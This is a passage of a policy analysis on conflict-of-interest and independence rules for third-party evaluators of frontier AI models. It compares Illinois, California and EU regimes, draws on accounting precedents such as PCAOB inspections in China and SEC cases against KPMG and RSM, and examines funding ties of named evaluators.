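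Many duties can be combined in the same way. The Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer keeps its documentation of model evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. These are different documents, but a developer that keeps both for the longer period complies with both rules. The Illinois period is longer only if the model stays deployed for more than five years.

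The rules on an auditor's own records are harder to reconcile. Illinois lets a developer impose security protocols that stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing material. The California law published by CalMatters requires a registered auditor to keep the documentation needed to show the basis of its results for at least ten years. An auditor working under both laws could not follow a strict Illinois protocol and also meet the California requirement. The developer can prevent this conflict, because Illinois permits such restrictions but doesn't require them. It could let the auditor keep an encrypted copy. It might instead store the evidence itself and guarantee access for ten years, though it is uncertain whether this would count as the auditor "retaining" the evidence.

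It is also unclear whether the California duty applies to an Illinois audit. The California law covers audits of controls needed for compliance with "state law", presumably California's. It also doesn't affect audits required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before its "effective dates". Illinois audits begin in 2028, and California's registration requirement begins in 2029. The Illinois audits would be exempt if the relevant date is 2029 and "any other statute" includes other states' statutes. A firm that issues one report for both states shouldn't rely on either assumption.

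Logging creates a similar difficulty. Under the Code, a developer may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs to a model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluator's express permission. But security staff will want records of what outsiders did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails of the files an evaluator opened and the operations it performed as a possible safeguard. The evaluator can give permission, or the developer can record who connected and when without storing the tests.

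Publication requirements are harder to reconcile. The published Illinois audit report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their conflicts of interest. The developer may redact whatever it must to comply with "any federal or State law", but the Act doesn't mention foreign law. If the lead auditor lives in Germany and her husband owns shares in the developer's parent, Illinois law would require the report to describe any resulting conflict, while European privacy law may forbid publishing the husband's name and holdings. Stating only that a close relative of a team member owns shares in the parent should satisfy both laws.

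If one government orders a company to hand over a document and another forbids it, no wording of the rule can resolve the conflict. The company can't follow the stricter law, because obeying either law means breaking the other.

### Laws that obstruct independence checks

To learn whether an auditor's husband owns shares in a developer, an evaluator must ask about the finances of someone it doesn't employ. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting this information. A legal obligation can provide one only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a duty under the Illinois Act doesn't count. The Code is voluntary, so it doesn't create a legal obligation either. Consent is a weak basis, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and the auditor can't consent on her husband's behalf. The evaluator would probably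 have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the family's privacy.

That basis supports narrow questions better than broad ones. An evaluator could give its staff a list of covered entities and ask them to confirm that neither they nor their close relatives own shares in any of them. It would need details only from staff who could not confirm this. Demanding everyone's brokerage statements would be much harder to justify. Screening for political or ideological conflicts would be harder still, because the GDPR gives special protection to information about political opinions.

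Under the GDPR, an order from a non-EU authority doesn't by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. If an Illinois investigator asked a Dublin evaluator for its staff declarations, the evaluator would need some other legal ground to send them.

**Later employment.** A promise not to work for a developer after an audit may be unenforceable in some places where an evaluator has offices. California voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, and since 2024 has done so regardless of where the contract was signed. German law generally allows an employer to enforce such a promise for up to two years, but only if it pays the employee at least half their former salary throughout that period.

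A statute can impose the waiting period directly. Under EU law, a partner responsible for auditing a listed company must wait two years before taking a key management position there. US law lets the individual take the job but puts the burden on the client. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year, so the company loses its auditor. The US approach is easier to use across borders because no court has to enforce a restriction against an employee.

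**Export controls.** Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. A French evaluator may therefore need a licence to see material that her American colleague can read freely. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which evaluators send queries to a model and read its answers, from white-box access, in which they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. White-box access is more likely to require a licence because it may reveal a lot about how the model was built, whereas black-box access reveals little. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but other controls can still apply to the weapons-related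 information that evaluators use in their tests.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage the security risks with measures such as staff screening, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators study a model without receiving its weights. These measures make leaks less likely, but they don't replace a licence. They also warn that an evaluator working for several developers could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. A developer worried about this might prefer an evaluator with no other clients, but that evaluator would be the most likely to depend on the developer for income.

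The rules for classified information are even more restrictive. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, and a firm under foreign ownership or influence needs special arrangements before it can hold classified material. Some foreign evaluators therefore can't test the most sensitive safeguards against nuclear weapons, however independent they are. A government body could run those tests and the outside evaluator could do the rest. The evaluator should then state in its report which conclusions it couldn't check. California already requires its registered auditors to describe material gaps in their access.

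A tie between an evaluator and a developer can be a state secret. If the evaluator's sister firm works for a developer's British defence subsidiary under a classified contract, telling the evaluator about the contract could be a crime. Other laws restrict what companies may tell foreign governments. France bars people from giving commercial or technical documents to foreign authorities as evidence except through treaty channels, and Switzerland makes it a crime to gather evidence on Swiss territory for a foreign state without permission. American courts sometimes order companies to produce documents despite such laws.

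The Illinois Act doesn't excuse a developer whose foreign affiliate can't lawfully answer an auditor's questions. Under Section 30, the Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The Act protects only the national security of the United States.

### American inspections of Chinese auditors

Financial regulators spent more than a decade dealing with a conflict like this. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. China refused to let it inspect audit firms on Chinese territory, saying that audit files might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would infringe its sovereignty.

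The dispute became urgent around 2011, after a series of accounting scandals at Chinese companies listed in the United States. The SEC asked auditors for their working papers on nine companies it was investigating. When the auditors refused, the SEC brought a case in December 2012 against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO. The firms replied that Chinese law barred them from giving the papers directly to a foreign regulator. In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge rejected this defence, because the firms had built large businesses while knowing they might not be able to cooperate with an investigation. He ordered a six-month ban on the four largest firms' work for US-listed companies.

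The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, and in February 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each and agreed to procedures for supplying papers in future investigations. A ban could have left many companies without an auditor, including American multinationals whose Chinese subsidiaries those firms audited. After the settlement, the PCAOB still could not carry out routine inspections.

Congress then directed the threat at the auditors' clients instead. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in December 2020, eight months after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin disclosed that employees had fabricated sales. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it couldn't fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong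 Kong, which put many Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings. Congress later shortened the three-year period to two.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and interview staff. Inspectors could view papers containing some sensitive information, such as personal data, but not take them away. That autumn more than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight. The sample is small and the PCAOB tends to pick risky audits, so the result can't show how much the lack of inspections had harmed Chinese audits in general.

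Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) studies foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because their governments refused it access. The auditors open to inspection did better on three measures: they issued more warnings that a client might fail, they reported more material weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed less sign of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspections may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, and none of the three measures captures independence directly. Still, the study gives some reason to think that evaluators behave better when a foreign regulator can check their work.

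The Chinese case suggests that punishing evaluators is a poor way to get access to foreign records when few other evaluators could replace them. Threatening their clients with a known penalty on a known date worked better, but the United States had that leverage because Chinese companies valued their American listings. Illinois has far less leverage. A developer with billions in revenue might rather pay a $3 million penalty than quarrel with a foreign government. Congress and the European Commission would be better placed to insist on access.

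### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who must act | Does it reconcile definitions? | Does it overcome blocked checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Two or more governments | Only if they first agree on a minimum | Often, because each government checks at home |
| Accepting an equivalent foreign rule | One legislature or regulator | Partly | Only if it also accepts the foreign regulator's findings |
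| A common professional code | A standard-setter, then regulators | Largely | No |
| A contract binding both groups | The developer, the evaluator and their parents | For one audit | Only where the law leaves companies a choice |

**Mutual recognition.** Governments that recognise each other's supervision don't need to send inspectors or personal files across a border. An Irish regulator could check an Irish evaluator's staff under Irish law and tell Illinois only whether they passed. The United States and the EU recognise each other's inspections of drug factories. They first agreed to do so in 1998, but American regulators didn't finish assessing the EU's national inspectorates for human medicines until 2019. Few regulators supervise evaluators of frontier AI yet, so there is little supervision to recognise. The US Constitution also forbids states such as Illinois to sign treaties, though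 Illinois agencies could cooperate informally with foreign ones.

Recognition can also spread each regime's weaknesses. If Illinois and the EU accepted each other's current definitions, the evaluator with $2,000 of shares could qualify in Illinois by meeting the Code's test. An evaluator that earned half its revenue from the Irish subsidiary could qualify in the EU by meeting the Illinois test. Illinois and the EU should therefore agree on a minimum list of disqualifying ties before recognising each other's evaluators.

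**Accepting an equivalent rule.** A legislature can accept compliance with another government's rule without asking for anything in return. Section 17 of the Illinois Act does this by letting developers follow designated federal rules instead. It sets conditions on safety incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, and a developer that meets the federal requirements can satisfy the whole Illinois Act. California's 2025 frontier law has a similar provision, but it covers only incident reporting.

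The audits can differ in scope, however. Under section 17, the federal audits need to cover only a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". An Illinois audit covers all the duties in section 10, including the safety framework's provisions on cybersecurity and internal governance. The condition that audit requirements be "substantially equivalent" might narrow this difference, but the agency would have to decide whether it does.

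Section 17 covers only federal rules, so neither an evaluation under the EU Code nor an audit under another state's law can replace an Illinois audit. If Congress doesn't act in time, the agency may have nothing to designate when audits begin. The White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't qualify even if it counted as guidance, because it is voluntary and section 17 covers only documents that require audits.

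The legislature could add foreign laws to section 17. If it does, it should have the agency compare the two rules separately on shares, income, former staff and affiliates. A single judgement that the EU Code is "equivalent" would hide where the rules differ.

A shared professional code could influence all three regimes without new legislation. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California's agency may adopt further professional standards on independence. According to the EU Code's recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same ground. A shared code could add to the statutory bans but not relax them, so Illinois would still disqualify the evaluator with $2,000 of shares.

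The lack of such a code came up when Illinois passed its law. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards or certifications. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. He may be right about their competence, but the two groups start with different independence rules. An accountant who breaks the profession's code can lose a licence, whereas most specialist evaluators have no professional body to discipline them. California's registry could partly fill that gap, because the state can remove an auditor of either kind.

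The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government AI institutes, is well placed to write a common code on evaluator independence but hasn't taken up the subject. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's first best-practice document is addressed to third-party evaluators and covers the choice of tests, ways to draw out a model's full abilities, record-keeping and debugging. It doesn't discuss who owns, funds or employs the evaluator. Its most relevant recommendation is preregistration, in which evaluators fix their objectives and methods before testing begins. This gives a biased evaluator less room to change the test after seeing the results, but doesn't remove the reason for the bias.

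The network's next steps don't include independence either. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul where members discussed how to evaluate AI agents, a topic that future guidance will emphasize. Members have also published papers on testing whole AI systems, sharing information and working with limited resources. In the paper on sharing information, the Canadian institute recommends disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details. The network could also recommend disclosing an evaluator's funders and other ties. It would have to be careful about going further, because some members evaluate models themselves and would be writing rules for their own work.

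A developer and an evaluator can agree in a contract on one definition of independence without waiting for any government. The contract could combine the bans from all three regimes, allow the evaluator to keep its evidence for ten years and require both corporate groups to disclose their dealings with each other. The parent companies should sign it too, because a developer can't make promises for its parent or for a sister company that it doesn't control. The parent can promise that every company under its control will cooperate.

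Such a contract can't authorise anything that the law forbids. If a foreign subsidiary needs government approval to release a file, its parent's promise doesn't supply that approval. The Chinese audit firms' experience suggests that a company gets little sympathy if it accepts an obligation knowing that it may be unable to meet it. The parties should therefore find out before the audit which affiliates can't answer questions, and decide what will happen if one of them matters to the audit. For example, the developer could agree to move its model weights out of a company whose records the evaluator isn't allowed to see, or to pay for a second evaluator that can lawfully see them.

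## Checking an evaluator, handling conflicts and repairing breaches

An evaluator checks its independence by comparing a list of the developer's covered entities with a list of its own owners, funders, sister firms, subcontractors and staff whose ties could count. The comparison is easy once both lists are complete, but even accounting firms with dedicated databases have failed to complete them, and several AI evaluators publish too little for an outsider to try compiling them.

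### From two lists to a decision

The developer supplies the first list of companies the rule covers, including its decisive compute partners. Each entry should give the company's legal name, registration number and country, and the reason the rule covers it. The number matters because companies change their names and staff misspell them. A senior officer should sign and date the list. The evaluator should then compare it with annual reports, ownership filings and news of recent deals to check for missing companies.

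The evaluator then puts the same questions to everyone on its own side:

- Do you own shares in a company on the list, or does it own any of yours?
- In the past 12 months, has it paid you, given you anything of value or become your business partner?
- Have you designed, built or advised on anything that the audit will examine?
- Have you worked for it in the past 12 months, or discussed a job there?

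Owners and sister firms can use their accounts to answer questions about ties to developers. Staff need only confirm that they and their close relatives have no such ties, since European privacy law makes broader questions hard to justify. Funders are easy to overlook because they take no part in the audit, but a donor who owns part of a developer could end an evaluator's work by not renewing a grant.

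For each tie, the evaluator should record its value, its dates, what share of the evaluator's annual income it represents and any connection with the subject of the audit. Those facts are usually enough to choose between disqualification, a safeguard and disclosure.

| Tie | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A company in the developer's group, or a decisive compute partner, owns part of the evaluator | Disqualify |
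| The evaluator directly owns shares in one of those companies | Sell them before the work begins, or disqualify |
| Those companies supply a material share of the evaluator's income, apart from the audit fee | Disqualify |
| The evaluator's side designed or built a safeguard under audit | Disqualify, wherever the work took place |
| One team member owns shares in the developer or recently worked there | Take that person off the team |
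| The developer gives free credits for testing its own models | Allow for the audit only, and disclose their value |
| A compute partner that isn't decisive pays the evaluator for unrelated work | Disclose |
| The evaluator buys ordinary services at market prices | Ignore |

The evaluator with the €600,000 Irish contract would fail because of its income. It could cancel the contract the day before the audit, but both sides could plan to resume it the day after. The Digital Services Act deals with this by restricting related services for 12 months before and after an audit.

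The person who hopes to win the audit shouldn't decide whether a tie matters. A small evaluator could give that decision to a board member or an outside lawyer. It should also repeat the check whenever either side merges, raises money or signs a large supply contract, and again before signing the report.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations from sources including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, and it doesn't charge for risk assessments. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could therefore set back METR's other work by withdrawing these tokens after an unfavourable report.

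METR refuses payment but still needs the developers' goodwill. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that relying on good relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, including its decision to offer them a "silent exit option". METR also competes with frontier laboratories for staff, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains. It promises to disclose any conflict it can't mitigate, a reasonable policy for an evaluator that depends on voluntary access.

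Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes the opposite view of payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. The norms set no limit on how much income may come from one client.

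METR's donors and Apollo's clients can both stop paying, but Apollo's clients include the companies it evaluates, so METR's model is safer when the findings may be unwelcome. Donor funding may not scale, though, because donors are unlikely to pay for every audit that Illinois will require.

An evaluator's donors can have ties to developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000 to Epoch, a research non-profit that tests models and tracks the industry. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, supplied about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million with published amounts. It bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025. Nothing suggests that either man influenced Epoch's results. Still, a donor who supplies most of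 an evaluator's money is in much the same position as a large shareholder, so Epoch should ask about such investments before evaluating Anthropic.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known test, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematical problems. Epoch approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to pay. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with others. OpenAI could therefore study most of the problems and solutions before testing, an advantage its competitors didn't have.

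Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. It asked for this before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper hadn't acknowledged OpenAI's support and that many contractors hadn't known about it. Epoch concedes that it was free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and should have been more open with them.

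The safeguards were weak as well. Fortune (2025) quotes Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, saying there was a "verbal agreement" not to train models on the problems. Besiroglu also described the separate set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch wrote that OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without their solutions. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the material, but people who read about o3's score in December could not take these arrangements into account.

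An independence rule should therefore void any contract term that stops an evaluator from naming a funder. Epoch has since become much more open. It lists its work for developers, including a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026, and says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It doesn't name the stocks, and a checker would need to know them now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

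### Purchases and alliances

An investment can suddenly give an evaluator a conflict of interest. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which labels training data and publishes rankings of AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. An independence test based only on voting rights would miss this tie, yet few people would trust Scale to audit Meta. Scale's rankings of Meta's competitors are also open to doubt, because low scores could help Meta, its largest shareholder.

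In March 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to buy Promptfoo (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). Promptfoo makes software for finding weaknesses in AI applications, such as leaks of private data. OpenAI said it would add this testing to Frontier, its platform for business agents, and keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version.

Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, an evaluator that uses its free software to test OpenAI's models will be relying on a tool made by the company under audit. That shouldn't disqualify the evaluator, which can inspect the code and keep an older version. A paid contract with Promptfoo would be different, because the evaluator's money would come from OpenAI's group.

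Consulting and accounting firms can acquire a similar interest without a change of ownership. TechInformed reports that Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey have joined OpenAI's "Frontier Alliances", which help businesses adopt its agents. Accenture also formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025. Accenture would therefore have to give up that arrangement before auditing Anthropic, and disclosing Avanade, its venture with Microsoft, wouldn't be enough. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. All these firms earn more when customers trust the products of the developers they work with, and an unfavourable audit could damage that trust.

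### Network firms

PwC's Irish and American firms have different owners, so neither is the other's subsidiary. A rule limited to corporate groups would treat them as unrelated. Accountants use the concept of a network firm to cover such cases.

Under the IESBA code, a network is a larger structure that exists for cooperation and whose members share at least one of the following: profits or costs; ownership, control or management; quality policies; a business strategy; a brand name; or a significant part of their professional resources. When one member audits a company's financial statements, all the others must also be independent of that company. For other assurance work, such as an audit of AI safety controls, the firm has to deal with another member's ties to the company only when it has reason to believe that they threaten the firm's own independence.

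The SEC counts the other members of an international network as part of the accounting firm, without that condition. An AI rule should do the same, because the Irish firm's income from a developer is a concern whether or not anyone in Chicago has asked about it. The rule should make an exception for ties that a reasonable inquiry wouldn't have revealed.

Specialist evaluators rarely belong to networks, but they do use staff from other organisations. When Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt worked for METR at OpenAI, Redwood didn't become a METR network firm, because a single contract doesn't create a shared structure. The rule should therefore count a subcontractor's employer separately for the length of the job. It should also count a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its legal status and handles its money. Apollo had one until it began converting to a public benefit corporation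 in January 2026. Such a corporation can sell shares, so a checker now needs to ask Apollo about its investors.

### Six evaluators under three rules

Counting how many of six organizations could audit OpenAI or Anthropic shows how the choice of covered entities could affect the supply of evaluators. The six are METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, Scale AI, Promptfoo and Accenture. An evaluator fails if a covered company owns part of it, is its commercial ally or has paid it in the past year for anything except evaluating the developer's models. It passes if its public statements rule out such ties. Otherwise the result is unknown, because missing information doesn't show that an evaluator has no such ties.

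The count ignores free credits at first, and leaves out staff shareholdings because none of the six evaluators publishes them in full. It treats Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon as OpenAI's partners, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. It also assumes that OpenAI completed its purchase of Promptfoo and that Amazon still holds the Scale shares it bought in 2024. The results are the author's application of this test, not a regulator's findings.

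| Evaluator | OpenAI alone | OpenAI's group | OpenAI's group and partners | Anthropic alone | Anthropic's group | Anthropic's group and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Passes | Unknown | Unknown | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Epoch AI | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unknown | Unknown | Fails |
| Apollo Research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scale AI | Unknown | Unknown | Fails | Unknown | Unknown | Fails |
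| Promptfoo | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accenture | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Number that pass** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Number that fail** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Number unknown** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Extending the rule to the corporate group changes only METR's result for OpenAI. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that may not cover the OpenAI Foundation, which is a non-profit, and METR's public list of donors ends with "many others". METR could settle this by saying whether the foundation has given it money. Extending the rule to compute partners changes more results. Epoch then fails for Anthropic because Google DeepMind paid it for an evaluation in 2026, and Scale fails for both developers because Amazon owns shares in it.

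At OpenAI, three of the four failures come from direct ties, so a narrower rule would turn only Scale's failure into a pass, and only if its unknown ties turned out to be harmless. Missing information is the larger obstacle and accounts for 17 of the 36 results. Apollo might pass every test if it published its investors and its income from each client.

The treatment of free credits matters more than any of the three boundaries. If they count as gifts, METR fails in every column and no evaluator passes. A developer could avoid this by limiting the credits to the audit and having METR pay for what it uses in its own research.

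The test misses an evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors. Promptfoo's results for Anthropic are unknown because its dealings with Anthropic aren't public, but even if it passed, Anthropic would have an auditor owned by its main competitor. A frontier AI rule should cover such ties, as Article 31 of the EU's AI Act does. The sample of six evaluators is too small and selective to show what share of all evaluators would pass, since several were included because their ties attracted attention.

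### Affiliates that KPMG and RSM missed

Financial auditors have done such checks for decades and still miss affiliates. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2014) describes services that KPMG sold to affiliates of three audit clients, with a different mistake in each case.

On 1 September 2006, a large financial services firm that was already a KPMG consulting customer bought the company that controlled one of KPMG's audit clients. Every annual report the client filed from then on disclosed the relationship and included a diagram of it. KPMG's audit teams didn't recognise the firm as an affiliate of the client until late 2011. By then KPMG had provided it with 67 prohibited management services and 20 restructuring services, among others, and had charged it contingent fees 26 times. Eight KPMG partners with links to the audit also owned shares in the financial services firm. The client's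 audit committee dismissed KPMG within weeks of learning about the mistake.

Before its appointment as another client's auditor in February 2008, KPMG knew it was providing bookkeeping and payroll services to the client's affiliates in 11 countries. It considered the services immaterial and planned to end them by July. The SEC's rules allowed no such transition period, so KPMG was in breach from its first day as auditor.

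In the remaining case, KPMG hired a tax lawyer who had just retired from a client's affiliate, then lent him back to do essentially his old job under his old supervisor. He worked 1,897 hours there. In a separate report issued the same day, the SEC (2014) warned audit firms against lending staff who would act as a client's employees. An AI evaluator that embeds engineers in a developer's safety team faces a similar risk, because the engineers can easily become part of the team whose work the evaluator will judge.

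KPMG paid $8.2 million, of which $5.3 million was a repayment of fees, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

RSM US had better tools, but its staff used them badly. The SEC's *In the Matter of RSM US LLP* (2019) found that the firm or other members of its network had prohibited ties to affiliates of at least 15 audit clients in 2014 and 2015, which affected more than 100 audit reports. RSM US had a database of its own clients, the network had a worldwide one, and staff had to complete a questionnaire about risks to independence. But some staff entered client names inconsistently or failed to mark companies as affiliates. Others skipped the questionnaire, answered it wrongly or didn't understand their search results.

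In one case, a tax partner at the network's Australian firm had sat on the board of a company's Australian subsidiary since 2012, but the firm hadn't recorded his role in the worldwide database. RSM US hadn't recorded that an investment firm had bought the company, which made the company an affiliate of another audit client. So neither firm could have found the conflict by searching. An RSM employee doing other work for the company noticed it in March 2015.

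RSM US paid a $950,000 penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings. It added searches, trained and disciplined staff, and set up a central team to check for conflicts. A specialist AI evaluator doesn't need all of this, but it should ask the developer about ties as well as search its own records, because each source can reveal a tie that the other missed.

### Repairing a breach

The IESBA code requires a firm that discovers a breach to end the tie that caused it, assess how far it affected the firm's objectivity and inform the client's governing body. If nothing else can fix the problem, the firm must give up the audit. An AI evaluator should also tell the regulator within days, since a developer may be relying on the report to release a model.

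It is harder to decide what to do with the work already done. RSM US discovered in early 2015 that it had sold software services to companies owned by two funds it audited, and it didn't issue the funds' 2014 audit reports. An evaluator should likewise withhold an unfinished report until someone without the tie has reviewed it. If the report is already public, the evaluator should attach a notice that describes the tie and the conclusions it could have affected. An unconnected evaluator can then repeat the work behind those conclusions. If the tie was a lead auditor's large shareholding, all of the work may need to be repeated.

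An evaluator can breach the rules through no fault of its own, for example when a developer buys one of its customers. In 2020 the SEC created a transition period for mergers, under which auditors must correct a resulting breach promptly, and no later than six months after the deal. It applies only to auditors that were independent beforehand and had procedures for spotting such deals. The transition period would have given KPMG time to end its services to the client's new parent, but only if KPMG had noticed the purchase. An AI rule could copy the provision for ordinary contracts, but it shouldn't cover safeguards that the evaluator built, because the evaluator would still be reviewing its own work after the contract ended.

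The SEC also required both firms to hire an outside consultant to review their repairs, and it set stricter independence rules for the consultant than some AI laws set for auditors. The consultant had to agree not to work for the firm or its affiliates in any capacity during the review or for two years afterwards. RSM US couldn't dismiss its consultant without the SEC staff's approval. A similar limit would make an AI evaluator less afraid of being dismissed halfway through the job.

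### When no evaluator passes

If every candidate evaluator fails the independence check, a regulator can change who pays for the evaluation, who chooses the evaluator or who does the work. Several of these changes would also help in years when some candidates pass, but they take time to set up.

An insurer, rather than the developer, could pay the evaluator. Like Scholl, the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and it proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that had to pay for an accident would have a financial interest in an honest assessment of the risk. The objection is that it would care only about losses it had to cover, and the worst AI accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay. Insurers may also not want the business. Brundage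 and colleagues mention pending requests to exclude AI risks from insurance policies. Insurers also invest their premiums, so whoever applies the independence rule would have to check whether they own shares in the developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for each of the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which should reduce concerns about competitors cooperating. Evaluators would rotate between developers.

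A fund weakens the link between one developer and its evaluator, but an evaluator could still worry about offending all the contributors at once. A levy on total computing costs would also be fairer than one on capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a levy on capital spending could charge Amazon far more than the developers under audit.

A regulator or accreditation body could assign the evaluator, as in the Gujarat experiment. This prevents a developer from choosing a lenient one, but it does little good if only one or two organisations qualify. The assigned evaluator might also lack the right skills. A milder version would let the developer propose an evaluator and let the regulator reject it, as the SEC did with the consultants at KPMG and RSM US.

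Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, don't hold shares in developers or rely on them for contracts, but governments have their own interests. In 2025 the British government signed an agreement with OpenAI that included possible investment in data centres, and a minister who wanted that investment might not welcome a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. A government institute would be most useful for the parts of an audit that no private evaluator can do independently.

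Two evaluators could instead work together, led by the one without disqualifying ties. Suppose a firm with the necessary biological expertise earns a fifth of its income from the developer's parent company. It could run the laboratory tests while the lead evaluator chose them, kept the raw results and wrote the conclusions. This is better than using the firm alone, but the lead evaluator may not know enough biology to notice a biased test. The two evaluators may also have ties to each other. METR receives money from the UK institute, for example, so a finding endorsed by both would carry less weight than one endorsed by two unconnected evaluators.

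The last resort is a waiver that lets an evaluator proceed despite a specified tie. A waiver is quick, but the exception can become routine, as the SEC staff's temporary relief on auditors' loans did. Each waiver should therefore cover only one audit. The regulator should publish the tie, the safeguards and the names of the evaluators that the developer approached, and should require a new search before granting another waiver. It should never let an evaluator review its own work on the main safeguard under audit, because the public would learn little more from the result than from the developer's own assurance.
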